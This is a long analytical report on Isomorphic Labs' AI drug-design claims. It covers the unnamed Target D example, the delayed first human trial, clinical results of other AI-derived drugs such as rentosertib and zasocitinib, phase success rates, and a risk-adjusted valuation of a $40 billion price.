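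Jaderberg also credits the "top-class drug hunters" who work alongside the machine-learning researchers. Experienced chemists can notice when a prediction makes no sense, or when a strong binder can't be manufactured. Each molecule they make and test gives the company data that outsiders lack. This advantage could outlast any single model. But large drug companies have many more chemists and decades of test results, so Isomorphic would have to combine the two better than they do.

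The value of a temporary lead depends on how the company uses it. By Paul and colleagues' figures, getting from a chosen target to a drug candidate takes four and a half years. To stay ahead throughout one project, Isomorphic would have to renew its lead about ten times if rivals need five months to catch up, but only twice if they need two years. A molecule it designs while ahead can still hold its value after rivals catch up, because a patent normally lasts 20 years from filing and competitors with equally good software cannot simply copy the drug. The lead is less durable as something to sell to partners, who can compare Isomorphic's offer with the latest open model each time they sign a contract.

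## Laboratory results and the wait for a first human trial

A temporary lead in design software is worth more to Isomorphic if it produces drugs the company owns. Hassabis and Jaderberg both say work on these drugs is going well, but the company has published very little laboratory data. It has also missed one target date for its first human trial and stopped repeating another.

### What the company has said about its own drugs

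In the November funding announcement, Isomorphic Labs reported "positive preclinical results" from its own cancer and immunology programmes. MoveTheNeedle.news pointed out that the company did not give the underlying data, name the first candidate or say when a person would first take it. In May, Hassabis had declined to name the drug or the disease, according to Quartz.

A positive preclinical result could mean, for example, that a compound blocks an enzyme in a test tube. It could also mean that the compound both blocks the enzyme and calms bowel inflammation in mice at a dose that does them no harm, which is a much better reason to expect a drug. Isomorphic's wording could cover either.

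Hassabis's count of more than 20 programmes is similarly broad and includes some that are still well short of human testing. In November 2026, Isomorphic Labs was advertising for a computational chemist to help improve leads in "active portfolio programs" until it could nominate a drug candidate. On its website, the company says only that its "lead internal programs" are advancing towards the clinic.

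Jaderberg made the boldest claim in a statement that Dina quoted in November: "Our hypothesis has been proven." Whether he is right depends on what the hypothesis was. Laboratory work can prove that AI can design molecules with chosen properties, but not that those molecules will treat a disease better than existing drugs do. The people who invested in November presumably expect both.

### The Target D example

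Jaderberg's September 2026 article on the company's website, *Building a new path to make medicines with AI*, includes one example with laboratory tests. The example concerns a protein that Jaderberg calls only Target D, according to 新智元's *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！AI用几天打穿10的60次方化学宇宙，制药业迎“iPhone时刻* (2026), an enthusiastic Chinese account of the article.

Isomorphic's drug designers first specified which protein the molecule should act on and how it should change the protein's activity. They also set requirements for selectivity, solubility and the ability to pass through cell membranes. An AI agent then generated molecules in batches and improved them over two to four days. It tried many kinds of chemical structure at first, then concentrated on the most promising.

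The agent had to balance properties that often conflict. Suppose compound A blocks half of KX1's activity at 5 nanomolar and dissolves up to 20 micrograms per millilitre. Compound B needs 8 nanomolar but dissolves up to 60 micrograms, and compound C needs 10 nanomolar and dissolves up to 40. B is better than C on both properties, so the team can drop C. Choosing between A and B means giving up some potency or some solubility. A and B are on the Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other option beats on one property without being worse on another. 新智元 reports that the agent reached this frontier for Target D within days.

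Researchers then tested some of the molecules in a laboratory, alongside reference molecules from the scientific literature that human experts had taken three to five years to develop. They measured how much each molecule changed the target's activity at increasing concentrations. This test is more useful than measuring binding alone, because a molecule can attach to a protein without affecting what it does. The AI-designed molecules reportedly did much better than the reference ones.

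If the account is accurate, the example is better evidence than the February benchmarks because it involved making new molecules. Its main weakness is that outsiders can't repeat the experiment without knowing the target. Isomorphic also chose the example, and one success doesn't show how often the method works. The reference molecules may not have been the best available, since drug companies often don't publish their strongest compounds.

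The two to four days cover only the computer design work. Making and testing the molecules takes longer, and 新智元 describes the results as a starting point for further development. In the KX1 example's terms, the results seem closer to a lead than to a candidate ready for animal safety tests.

Jaderberg also reportedly claims in his article that IsoDDE has found new biological mechanisms and designed molecules that open previously unknown pockets in proteins, and that laboratory tests confirmed their effects. The account does not name the proteins. Isomorphic has named proteins such as cereblon when describing its benchmarks, but it presented them as tests of the engine, not as targets of its own drugs.

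Some of this secrecy is normal. Drug companies usually keep a molecule's structure private until they have applied for a patent, and patent offices generally publish applications 18 months after the first filing. Before then, a company can still, for example, name the target and present animal results at a conference without showing the structure.

### How often laboratory success carries over to people

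Nearly every drug that fails in human trials had encouraging laboratory results, because a company would not otherwise have paid for the trials. The Eli Lilly team whose cost estimates appear earlier also estimated what share of candidates pass each stage. The table applies those rates to 100 candidates entering animal safety tests and other preclinical work.

| Stage | Chance of passing | Candidates left out of 100 |
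|---|---|---|
| Preclinical tests | 69% | 69 |
| Phase 1 | 54% | 37 |
| Phase 2 | 34% | 13 |
| Phase 3 | 70% | 9 |
| Regulatory review | 91% | 8 |

About 8% of the candidates become approved drugs, as do about 12% of those that reach Phase 1. Rebecca Paul, Isomorphic's head of drug design, has given a similar figure. Preipomedia's *The Breakdown* quotes her as saying that 90% of compounds entering human trials fail.

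The company expects its drugs to do better. Murdoch told Nolan in 2025 that he wanted researchers eventually to be completely convinced that a drug would work before they tested it in people. Jaderberg said in April 2026 that the company's molecules were very potent, which could mean lower doses and fewer side effects, according to WIRED's *AI-Designed Drugs by a DeepMind Spinoff Are Headed to Human Trials*. A lower dose of a more potent drug could plausibly reduce side effects that arise when a drug hits the wrong protein, but it would not help if blocking the right protein is itself harmful.

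Better molecules could improve the odds in Phase 1, but by the Lilly team's figures, even if every drug passed that phase, the overall chance of approval would rise only from 12% to 22%. Most of the remaining failures come in Phase 2, where even a well-designed molecule can fail because it acts on the wrong target.

The choice of target could make more difference at that stage. In written evidence to a UK parliamentary inquiry into personalised medicine in 2026, Isomorphic Labs cited research showing that drugs with support from human genetics are more than 2.5 times as likely to succeed in trials. For KX1, such support might be a finding that people born with a less active version of the enzyme rarely develop the bowel disease. Outsiders could look for similar evidence for Isomorphic's drugs if they knew the targets, so the undisclosed targets are a bigger problem for investors than the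 undisclosed chemical structures.

### What regulators require before the first dose

Before a first trial, a company must persuade a regulator that the starting dose is unlikely to cause serious harm. It needs safety tests, a reliable way to make the drug and a detailed trial plan.

For the safety tests, the KX1 team would typically give rats and dogs a range of daily doses for two to four weeks, then examine their organs for damage. The animals generally have to take the drug for at least as long as the human volunteers will. Researchers also run separate tests for effects on the heart, breathing and nervous system, and for DNA damage.

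The team uses the results to calculate a starting dose:

starting dose = (highest harmless animal dose ÷ species factor) ÷ 10

Suppose the highest harmless daily dose is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight in rats and 10 in dogs. Small animals usually tolerate more of a drug per kilogram than people do, so the team divides the rat dose by 6.2 and the dog dose by 1.8, standard factors that adjust for body surface area. The human equivalents are 8.1 and 5.6 milligrams per kilogram. The team divides the lower dose by ten for safety, so a 60-kilogram volunteer would start on about 33 milligrams.

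The first participants in trials of drugs for advanced cancer are usually patients with few other options, so regulators ask for fewer tests beforehand and allow a starting dose closer to the harmful range. This could help Isomorphic if its first drug is for cancer, but the company has not said whether it is.

The company must also make enough of the drug. Early laboratory tests use milligrams, but animal studies and a first trial can need hundreds of grams or more. The batch for human use has to come from a facility that meets pharmaceutical standards, and the company must show that the drug is pure and will not break down during the trial.

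The trial plan sets out who can take part, how quickly doses will rise and which side effects would stop the trial. The regulator and an ethics committee both review it. According to Isomorphic's evidence to Parliament, Britain introduced a 14-day assessment route for Phase 1 trials in April 2026. The FDA's assessment period is 30 days.

### Which of these steps better design can shorten

Isomorphic's claims about speed mostly concern the years before these tests. The company told Parliament in its evidence that the industry takes six years on average to find a target and a potential drug, and that AI can reduce this to months. Hassabis made a similar prediction in Bloomberg's *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months* (2025), saying he hoped this would happen within a couple of years.

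The safety tests are harder to speed up, because a four-week animal study takes four weeks even if AI designed the molecule. IEEE Spectrum's *How a Google DeepMind Spin-Off Hunts Hidden Drug Targets* (2026) gives this as one reason so few AI-designed medicines have reached patients.

Good design can still save time indirectly. A potent drug needs a smaller dose, so there is less to manufacture, and a molecule with a simple structure is easier to make in bulk. The largest saving would come from avoiding a failure. If the KX1 drug damaged the dogs' livers, the team might have to redesign the molecule and lose a year or more, a delay that a model could prevent by predicting the damage in advance.

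Isomorphic told Parliament that new laboratory methods could produce training data that "could one day lead to" computer predictions of toxicity in the earliest phases of drug discovery. 新智元 credits IsoDDE with handling toxicity already. The company may have models that predict some kinds of harm, but its own more cautious statement is the better guide.

It also asked the British government to set up a commission on regulating AI in drug discovery, partly because companies don't know how regulators will treat computer predictions in an application. This uncertainty probably has little effect on the timing of Isomorphic's first trial, because the company can support an application with ordinary animal and manufacturing data.

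### How the date of the first trial changed

Hassabis first said Isomorphic would have drugs in human trials by the end of 2025. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026 (Reuters, *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*, 2026).

| Date | Speaker | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Hassabis | Drugs in trials by the end of 2025 | Reuters |
| July 2025 | Murdoch | Trials are "very close" | Nolan |
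| January 2026 | Hassabis | First trials by the end of 2026 | Reuters |
| February 2026 | Jaderberg | "Pushing really hard toward the clinic", with no delays | Endpoints News |
| April 2026 | Jaderberg | "Gearing up", with no date | WIRED |
| May 2026 | Hassabis | The 2025 date referred to preclinical work | Quartz |
| November 2026 | Hassabis | No updated target, with more to announce in 2027 | Dina |

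By the start of December, little time remained to meet the 2026 target. The FDA would normally have had to receive an application by 1 December for a US trial to begin by 31 December. The British approval process is faster, so a trial there was still possible.

Hassabis said regulatory submissions were on track, which leaves open whether Isomorphic had already made one. The FDA keeps such applications confidential unless the company has disclosed them. US law does not require companies to list Phase 1 trials on the public register, although many do. The lack of a public US record would therefore be weak evidence that Isomorphic had not applied.

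### Two explanations for the delay

Hassabis says he misspoke about 2025. He told Endpoints News that he had been referring to the choice of the company's first preclinical candidate. In May, he told Bloomberg that he had meant preclinical trials, which the company had since begun, according to Quartz. The two accounts are fairly easy to reconcile, because a company starts formal safety tests after it chooses a candidate.

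His explanation also fits the usual timetable. The Lilly team allowed one year for preclinical tests. If Isomorphic chose its first candidate around the end of 2025, a trial would normally start around the end of 2026, and a delay of a few months into 2027 would be unremarkable.

Murdoch's comments are harder to reconcile with Hassabis's correction. In July 2025 he called human trials the company's "next big milestone" and said it was already hiring for them. This would be an odd description if Isomorphic had yet to choose a candidate and still had a year of safety tests ahead. The correction also doesn't explain why Hassabis stopped repeating the end-of-2026 target in November.

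The work probably took longer than the company's leaders expected, whatever Hassabis originally meant. The reason for the delay matters more than the lost time. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a one-year delay reduces the present value of a drug's future profits by about 9%, but a serious safety problem could end a programme. Nothing public suggests that Isomorphic has found such a problem, and it may have set an optimistic date or decided to wait for a better molecule.

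The delay weakens the claim that AI can reduce discovery to months. Isomorphic launched in November 2021 and was running preclinical trials by May 2026, four and a half years later, which is as long as the Lilly team allowed for an ordinary project to get from a chosen target to a candidate. The comparison is a little unfair, because Isomorphic spent part of those years hiring staff and building its models, and it has not disclosed when it began work on its first drug. Its later programmes should be faster if the engine works as the company claims.

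## Human trials of AI-designed drugs from other companies

Isomorphic has no results in people yet, but other companies have been running human trials of AI-derived drugs for about a decade. Their record is the closest guide to how Isomorphic's drugs might do. So far, these drugs seem to pass Phase 1 more often than ordinary ones but have shown no clear advantage in Phase 2. As of early December 2026, no regulator had approved an AI-designed drug.

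### What counts as an AI drug

An AI model may identify the protein a drug should target, design a molecule against a protein that biologists already knew was important, or find a new use for an existing drug. Sometimes a team uses AI only to speed up one step, such as ranking variants for chemists to make.

The number of AI drugs depends on which of these a researcher counts. The best-known count, published in 2024 by Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), includes all of them except the last. According to IntuitionLabs, a company that sells AI services to the drug industry, the analysis found 67 AI-discovered drugs among 6,147 in clinical development, or about 1%. AI had found the target for only 24 of the 67. FDA approval records can't be used to settle the number, because they do not classify drugs by whether AI helped discover them (IntuitionLabs, *AI-Discovered Drugs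 in Clinical Trials 2026*, 2026).

Regulators have already approved an AI-designed drug if the term includes existing drugs for which AI found a new use. In February 2020 the London company BenevolentAI used its software to identify baricitinib, Eli Lilly's arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. The FDA approved that use in 2022. Because baricitinib existed long before BenevolentAI looked at it, the approval is not evidence that AI can design a drug.

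A cancer treatment from MSD and Moderna is another borderline case, because AI helps to decide what goes into each patient's dose rather than designing one molecule for everybody. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) describes a Phase 3 trial in which AI chooses the tumour targets for each patient. The companies make an mRNA treatment from those targets and give it alongside Keytruda. They have announced that the trial met its goal of delaying the cancer's return.

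No AI-designed drug had been approved as of November 2026. Dina relayed Bloomberg's statement to that effect on 17 November, and AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), last checked on 18 November, also lists no FDA approval. The candidate closest to approval, the psoriasis pill zasocitinib, is due for a decision in March 2027.

### Rentosertib in lung fibrosis

Rentosertib is the strongest example of AI both finding a drug's target and designing the molecule. Insilico Medicine, a company listed in Hong Kong, developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico's software analysed data from patients' tissue and proposed an enzyme called TNIK as the target. Other models then generated molecules to block it. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, these models searched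 for molecules that would form hydrogen bonds with a particular part of the enzyme and fill a deep pocket beside it.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that Insilico took about 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a candidate. Paul and colleagues allowed four and a half years for an ordinary project to go from a chosen target to a candidate. This is good evidence that AI can shorten the early steps, although one fast project may not be typical.

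Insilico's cost comparison appears to overstate its savings. *AI到底能不能提高药物研发成功率？* (林, 2026) relays the company's figures of $0.2 million, $0.4 million and $2 million for the three steps from target to candidate, compared with $94 million, $166 million and $414 million by traditional methods. The traditional figures match Paul and colleagues' costs per launched drug, which include failed projects and the cost of capital, while Insilico's appear to cover a single project. On a like-for-like basis, Insilico's total is $2.6 million against $13.5 million by traditional methods, a saving of about 80%. This is still substantial, but both totals are small compared with the cost of the trials.

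A Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people found the drug safe enough to continue. Insilico then ran a randomised Phase 2a trial in 71 patients at 21 Chinese sites, according to *Redefining drug discovery*. The company split the patients evenly among three doses and a placebo, and treated them for 12 weeks while they stayed on their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects included liver toxicity and diarrhoea.

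The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can breathe out after a full breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that it rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* compares the gain with about 80 millilitres, the smallest change that doctors consider meaningful for patients.

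This is an encouraging result, but each group had only about 18 people. The 95% confidence intervals run from 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the highest dose and from −116.1 to 75.6 for placebo. They overlap, so chance could account for a good part of the difference. Twelve weeks is also a short time for a disease that progresses over years. Other lung fibrosis drugs have looked promising at this stage and then failed. Pamrevlumab, an antibody from the American company FibroGen, slowed the loss of lung capacity in a Phase 2 trial of 103 patients, but not in Phase 3.

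Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had treated the first patient in its own Phase 3 trial of rentosertib. The trial will compare the drug with a placebo for a year in about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres. The public registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results. Feng Ren, Insilico's co-chief executive, told a forum in Shanghai that people at the company were a little nervous because they did not know whether the trial would succeed. Insilico also plans a Phase 2a trial of 60 patients in the United States.

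### Zasocitinib in psoriasis

Zasocitinib is further along than rentosertib, but AI played a smaller part in its development. The drug blocks TYK2, an enzyme that relays the immune signals behind psoriasis, a disease that causes scaly patches of skin. AI did not find this target. Bristol Myers Squibb's deucravacitinib, sold as Sotyktu, already blocked TYK2 and won approval for psoriasis in 2022, according to BioPharma Dive.

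Nimbus Therapeutics, an American company, wanted a molecule to block TYK2 more strongly without blocking closely related enzymes. It used software from Schrödinger to assess more than 13,000 compounds, combining machine learning with physics-based simulation. According to Dermatology Times, the software let chemists predict how well a compound would fit the enzyme's pocket before they made it. Isomorphic does similar work for its partners.

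Fierce Biotech's *Takeda bets $4B upfront on Nimbus' phase 3-ready prospect* reported that, after a Phase 2b trial, the Japanese drug company Takeda agreed to pay $4 billion upfront for the Nimbus subsidiary that owned the drug. That is almost 50 times what Lilly and Novartis together paid Isomorphic upfront in 2024, though Takeda was buying a whole drug with evidence from patients.

In two placebo-controlled Phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. About 30% of patients on the drug had completely clear skin, AJMC (2025) reported. Takeda then ran a Phase 3 trial comparing zasocitinib directly with deucravacitinib. Stein Gold (2026) reported in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* that 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks,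 compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib.

Stein Gold, who led the trial, attributes the gap to zasocitinib's greater selectivity and longer blocking of IL-23, one of the immune signals that TYK2 relays. Modelling of the two drugs at the doses patients take supports this explanation, predicting that zasocitinib blocks about 91% of TYK2 activity over a day and deucravacitinib about 24%, according to an interview in Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*.

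pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reported that the FDA has given zasocitinib a priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027. If the FDA approves it, many news outlets will probably call it the first AI-designed drug. Peter Tummino, who runs research and development at Nimbus, has declined to call it the first AI-approved drug because the company found the molecule in 2020, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The discovery relied heavily on physics simulations, a method decades older than current AI models.

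For Isomorphic, the label matters less than the comparison with deucravacitinib. Both drugs target the same enzyme, TYK2, in the same disease, so the difference in their results comes largely from the molecules and their doses. Better design raised the share of patients with completely clear skin by a factor of about 2.6, which was possible because TYK2 was the right target.

### Programmes that failed or stopped

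| Drug | Company | Condition | What AI or simulation did | Last trial | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REC-994 | Recursion | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Matched an existing compound to the disease | Phase 2 | Safe, but little sign of benefit |
| BEN-2293 | BenevolentAI | Eczema | Helped choose the target | Phase 2a | Did not reduce itch or inflammation |
| VRG50635 | Verge Genomics | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Chose the target | Early-stage trial | Went no further |
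| EXS-21546 | Exscientia | Solid tumours | Designed the molecule | Phase 1/2 | Company stopped it |
| DSP-1181 | Exscientia and Sumitomo | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Designed the molecule | Phase 1 | Dropped despite good safety |
| SGR-2921 | Schrödinger | Acute myeloid leukaemia | Helped design the molecule | Phase 1 | Halted after two deaths |

Recursion, an American company, found REC-994 by photographing cells. Its researchers switched off a gene linked to the brain disease, which changed how the cells looked, and used machine learning to find compounds that made them look normal again. The 62 patients in the Phase 2 trial tolerated the drug well. Early brain scans suggested that it might shrink the malformations, but longer follow-up did not confirm this, and Recursion dropped the programme in 2025.

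BenevolentAI's software searched research papers and biological data for links between proteins and diseases. It linked a family of nerve-growth receptors to eczema, and the company developed BEN-2293, a cream that blocks them. The cream was safe but did not work. BenevolentAI later cut 30% of its workforce, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review. Verge's ALS drug also started from a target that AI had picked. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) lists it among the field's high-profile setbacks.

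Exscientia's programmes are harder to interpret. EXS-21546 blocked the A2A receptor, through which tumours can suppress nearby immune cells. Exscientia stopped the programme after a competitor's data suggested that this approach had limited effect. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that such decisions often reflect competition or business strategy as well as the drug's own results. Sumitomo and Exscientia's DSP-1181 was one of the first AI-designed molecules to enter a human trial. Recursion bought Exscientia in 2024.

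Schrödinger, which sells some of the industry's most widely used simulation tools, halted its leukaemia trial of SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths, IntuitionLabs reports. The trial is a warning about relying too much on design software. The deaths don't necessarily mean that the design was poor, because the patients were very ill and the target itself may have been dangerous to block.

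### Success rates by phase

Judging whether AI-designed drugs do better than others requires comparing their successes and failures with the industry's usual success rates, and estimates of those rates vary by source.

| Phase | Lilly team, 2010 | AI-discovered drugs, to the end of 2023 | AI-enabled drugs at small companies, 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 54% | 21 of 24 (87.5%) | 75% |
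| Phase 2 | 34% | 4 of 10 (40%) | Similar to other small companies |
| Phase 3 | 70% | No results | Too few to analyse |

More recent industry estimates put the Phase 2 success rate at around 29%. The FDA's public guide lists rates of about 70%, 33% and 25–30% for the three phases. Its Phase 3 figure is far below other estimates, probably because the percentages were originally shares of all the drugs that entered human testing. If so, 33 of every 70 drugs that reached Phase 2 would pass it, or 47%, and more than three-quarters of those that reached Phase 3 would pass.

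Success rates also vary widely by disease. *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* cites an overall success rate of 13.8% from first human trial to approval, but only 3.4% for cancer drugs and 20.9% for all others. Isomorphic's programmes are mainly in cancer and immune disease, so an industry average could overstate its chances. The usual benchmark for the overall rate is 10%. In *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier estimates used short time frames and biased methods.

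The AI figures in the middle column come from a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues. They studied more than 100 companies founded around AI and found 75 drugs that had entered human trials since 2015, according to *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine*. About half of the studies were in cancer. Articles on AI drugs still frequently quote the results, often without mentioning how few of the drugs had finished trials.

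With 24 drugs, the true Phase 1 success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 97%, which still looks better than the industry's record. If the true rate were 65%, near the top of the historical range, 24 drugs would produce 21 or more successes only about 1% of the time. The Phase 2 figure is much weaker evidence, because with ten drugs the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* relays a PitchBook report that compared the 40% with an industry average of 29%, but ten drugs with a 29% success rate would still produce at least four successes about one time in three.

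Newer data supports the Phase 1 result, though the advantage is smaller. The IQVIA Institute, part of a company that runs clinical trials and sells data on them, compared AI-enabled drugs at small companies with other drugs at companies of similar size. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, puts the Phase 1 success rate of the AI-enabled drugs at 75% over the latest three years. Roland argues that their Phase 2 success rate would have dropped if AI were merely pushing weak drugs through Phase 1, and it did not. The sample was still fairly small, because the researchers included only programmes where they could verify that AI had played a part. Success rates across the whole industry had not changed.

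A 75% pass rate in Phase 1 would raise the overall chance of approval from 12% to 16%, based on the Lilly team's figures, if nothing else changed. BCG also expected a modest positive net effect, according to ProMarket. BCG's projection assumed that AI drugs would do as well as others in Phase 3, where they had no track record.

The companies' choice of targets may explain some of the Phase 1 advantage. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* summarises an argument by Bender and colleagues that most AI-derived programmes work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. In Roland's data, the largest group of programmes used AI to design a molecule against a known target, which fits this argument. Generate Biomedicines' asthma antibody GB-0895, now in two Phase 3 trials of 786 people each, is one example. Another antibody against the same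 protein was already on the market, and Generate used AI to make GB-0895 bind more tightly and last longer.

Known targets should also help in Phase 2, because earlier drugs have often shown that blocking them has some benefit. An ordinary Phase 2 success rate is therefore slightly disappointing for AI companies that mostly chose such targets. Isomorphic's partners have given it unusually difficult targets, so its results could look worse than those companies' results even if its technology is better.

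Unfinished trials also add uncertainty. At the end of 2023, 67 of the 75 drugs in the BCG analysis were still in trials, and the ones that finish first are not a random sample. A trial may stop within months if the drug causes serious harm, while a successful drug has to complete its trial, which would make early counts too pessimistic. But small companies have good reason to announce positive results quickly and say little about drugs they have shelved, which would have the opposite effect.

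### A poor molecule or a wrong target

A drug can fail because the molecule damages the liver, leaves the body too quickly, or never reaches the diseased tissue at a high enough dose. Better design can fix these problems, but it can't make a drug work if the idea behind it is wrong, for example if KX1 turned out not to drive the bowel disease.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains the AI results by the difference between what Phase 1 and Phase 2 test. AI-designed molecules do well in Phase 1, which mainly tests properties of the molecule, such as its safety and how the body handles it. Their advantage disappears in Phase 2, which tests whether acting on the target helps patients. This is the most natural reading of the figures, though the ten drugs that had finished Phase 2 are too few to support it on their own.

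Some molecules reach Phase 2 with faults that only show up there, so the split between phases is not that clean. *Phase II failures* (Arrowsmith, 2011) examined 87 failures for which companies had given a reason. Lack of efficacy accounted for 51%, strategic decisions for 29% and safety for 19%. The rough estimate below applies those shares to the failures expected among 100 drugs entering Phase 2, using the Lilly team's success rate.

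| Outcome in Phase 2 | Drugs out of 100 | Could a better molecule have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 34 | Not needed |
| Fails for lack of efficacy | 34 | Sometimes |
| Fails on safety | 13 | Often |
| Company stops it for strategic reasons | 19 | Rarely |

When a trial fails for "lack of efficacy", the target may be wrong, or the drug may not have blocked it well enough to test the idea. Companies often can't tell which. In *Can the flow of medicines be improved?* (2012), Morgan and colleagues at Pfizer reviewed 44 of the company's Phase 2 programmes and found that in 43% of them they could not conclude whether the drug had tested its mechanism adequately.

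These figures allow a crude estimate of how many of the 66 failures came from wrong targets and how many from poor molecules. If every efficacy failure came from a wrong target, wrong targets would account for 34 failures (about half) and poor molecules for the 13 safety failures (about a fifth). If instead 43% of the efficacy failures came from molecules that never properly tested whether the target was right, poor molecules would account for about 15 more, bringing their total to 28 (42%) and leaving 19 (29%) for wrong targets. Counting every safety failure as a molecule failure overstates what better design could prevent, because blocking some proteins is harmful whatever molecule does it.

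On the more favourable split, perfect molecules would raise the Phase 2 success rate from 34% to 62%, which is the best argument for Isomorphic's approach. Zasocitinib's win over deucravacitinib shows that a better molecule can provide much more benefit from a known target. But judging by Roland's figures, AI companies as a group do not appear to have achieved anything like that increase. Their design tools may have been too weak, since most of the drugs in these studies predate the current models, or the less favourable split may be more accurate.

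Phase 3 trials have the same problem and cost more than earlier trials. Of 640 Phase 3 trials that Hwang and colleagues studied, 54% failed, nearly 57% of those because of inadequate efficacy.

### Whether AI can also choose better targets

AI companies reply that they can also help choose which proteins to target. In *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, BCG's summary of the 2024 analysis, Jayanth says that many companies are investing in models of what drives a disease and which proteins to target, and that these models could improve Phase 2 and 3 results. Isomorphic plans to spend some of its new funding on such models.

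There is some evidence that AI can choose good drug targets, but not much. Rentosertib is the best example, because AI chose a target that researchers had not previously linked to lung fibrosis and the first results in patients were positive. AI also helped choose the targets for BEN-2293 and VRG50635, and both drugs failed. Most new targets fail regardless of who picks them, so three drugs are far too few to judge the method.

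Lack of data may be the main obstacle. Models that predict protein structure learned from a public archive of structures carefully measured over decades, and nothing comparable exists for human disease. Primack and Rychlewski report that a 2026 paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, which called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited", blames much of the problem on cell data that is too sparse or too messy. Derek Lowe, who writes about the drug industry, doubts that anyone knows how to clean up the data. Robert Nelsen of the investment firm Arch Venture Partners expects AI to transform the industry once there is enough data on cells and populations.

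Michael Levitt, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computer models of molecules, made a similar point at the Shanghai forum. Levitt said scientists have good computational models of atoms and proteins but none of a patient, and the hundred patients in a trial all differ. Zhenglong Tian, of Shanghai Pharmaceuticals' research institute, added that companies rarely share data from failures. Researchers need those results to train a model of disease to recognize which plausible targets are wrong. Isomorphic's partners hold many of them, so its access to their data could matter more for modeling disease than for predicting structures.

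Better design could also make the bottleneck worse. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares Phase 2 to a slow toll booth that fast cars reach sooner but pass no faster. Bruce Booth, a biotechnology investor who believes in AI drug discovery, has likewise warned that an abundance of new candidates could lower the industry's productivity in the near term. If AI makes it cheap to produce good molecules against unproven targets, companies may run more Phase 2 trials that fail. To reach the "hundreds of drugs a year" that Hassabis is aiming for, Isomorphic would need either much better targets or the money to test many wrong ones.

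## What a $40 billion price assumes

Isomorphic makes no profit, so investors can't base a price on its earnings. Analysts usually value a company with drugs in development by estimating what each drug might earn, reducing that for the chance of failure and the years of waiting, and adding up the results. For Isomorphic's 20 or so programmes, this method gives less than $2 billion on ordinary assumptions. Most of a $40 billion price is therefore a bet on drugs that the company has not begun to design.

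### Valuing one untested drug

Analysts call the result of this calculation the risk-adjusted net present value (rNPV). In its simplest form, with one payoff at approval and no costs, it is:

rNPV = value at approval × chance of approval ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

Here *t* is the number of years until approval and *r* is the discount rate, the yearly return that investors want for tying up their money. The chance of approval already covers the risk of failed trials, so the discount rate doesn't need to include it.

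Suppose a drug would be worth $5 billion on the day a regulator approved it. When it enters Phase 1, it has a 10% chance of approval, which would come eight years later. The 10% chance reduces the expected value to $500 million. Discounting that at 10% a year for eight years gives a value of $233 million at the start of Phase 1.

Twenty such drugs would be worth about $4.7 billion. A company would need 172 of them to be worth $40 billion, or 86 if each had a 20% chance of approval.

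The 10% is realistic, but the example leaves out the cost of the trials. It also starts at Phase 1, which none of Isomorphic's drugs had reached.

### Adding published odds and trial costs

The Eli Lilly team's 2010 estimates can replace most of the invented inputs. The estimated success rates give an 11.7% chance of approval from the start of Phase 1, and the estimated timings also add up to eight years. The table doubles the team's trial cost estimates to allow for inflation and assumes the company pays for each phase when it begins. The $5 billion and the 10% discount rate are still assumptions.

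| Event | Chance of reaching it | Years from now | Cost or payoff ($ million) | Weighted by chance ($ million) | Value today ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 begins | 100% | 0 | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Phase 2 begins | 54% | 1.5 | −80 | −43 | −37 |
| Phase 3 begins | 18.4% | 4 | −300 | −55 | −38 |
| Company applies for approval | 12.9% | 6.5 | −80 | −10 | −6 |
| Regulator approves the drug | 11.7% | 8 | +5,000 | +585 | +273 |
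| Total | | | | +446 | +162 |

The slightly better odds raise the payoff to $273 million per drug. Subtracting the $111 million cost of trials leaves $162 million, so reaching $40 billion would take almost 250 drugs.

Isomorphic's most advanced drugs are at an earlier stage. A candidate about to start animal safety tests has a 69% chance of reaching Phase 1 and needs another year and about $10 million of work. These adjustments reduce its value to $92 million. A project that has only just chosen its target is worth about $15 million. On the Lilly team's figures, only half of such projects produce a candidate, and that takes four and a half years.

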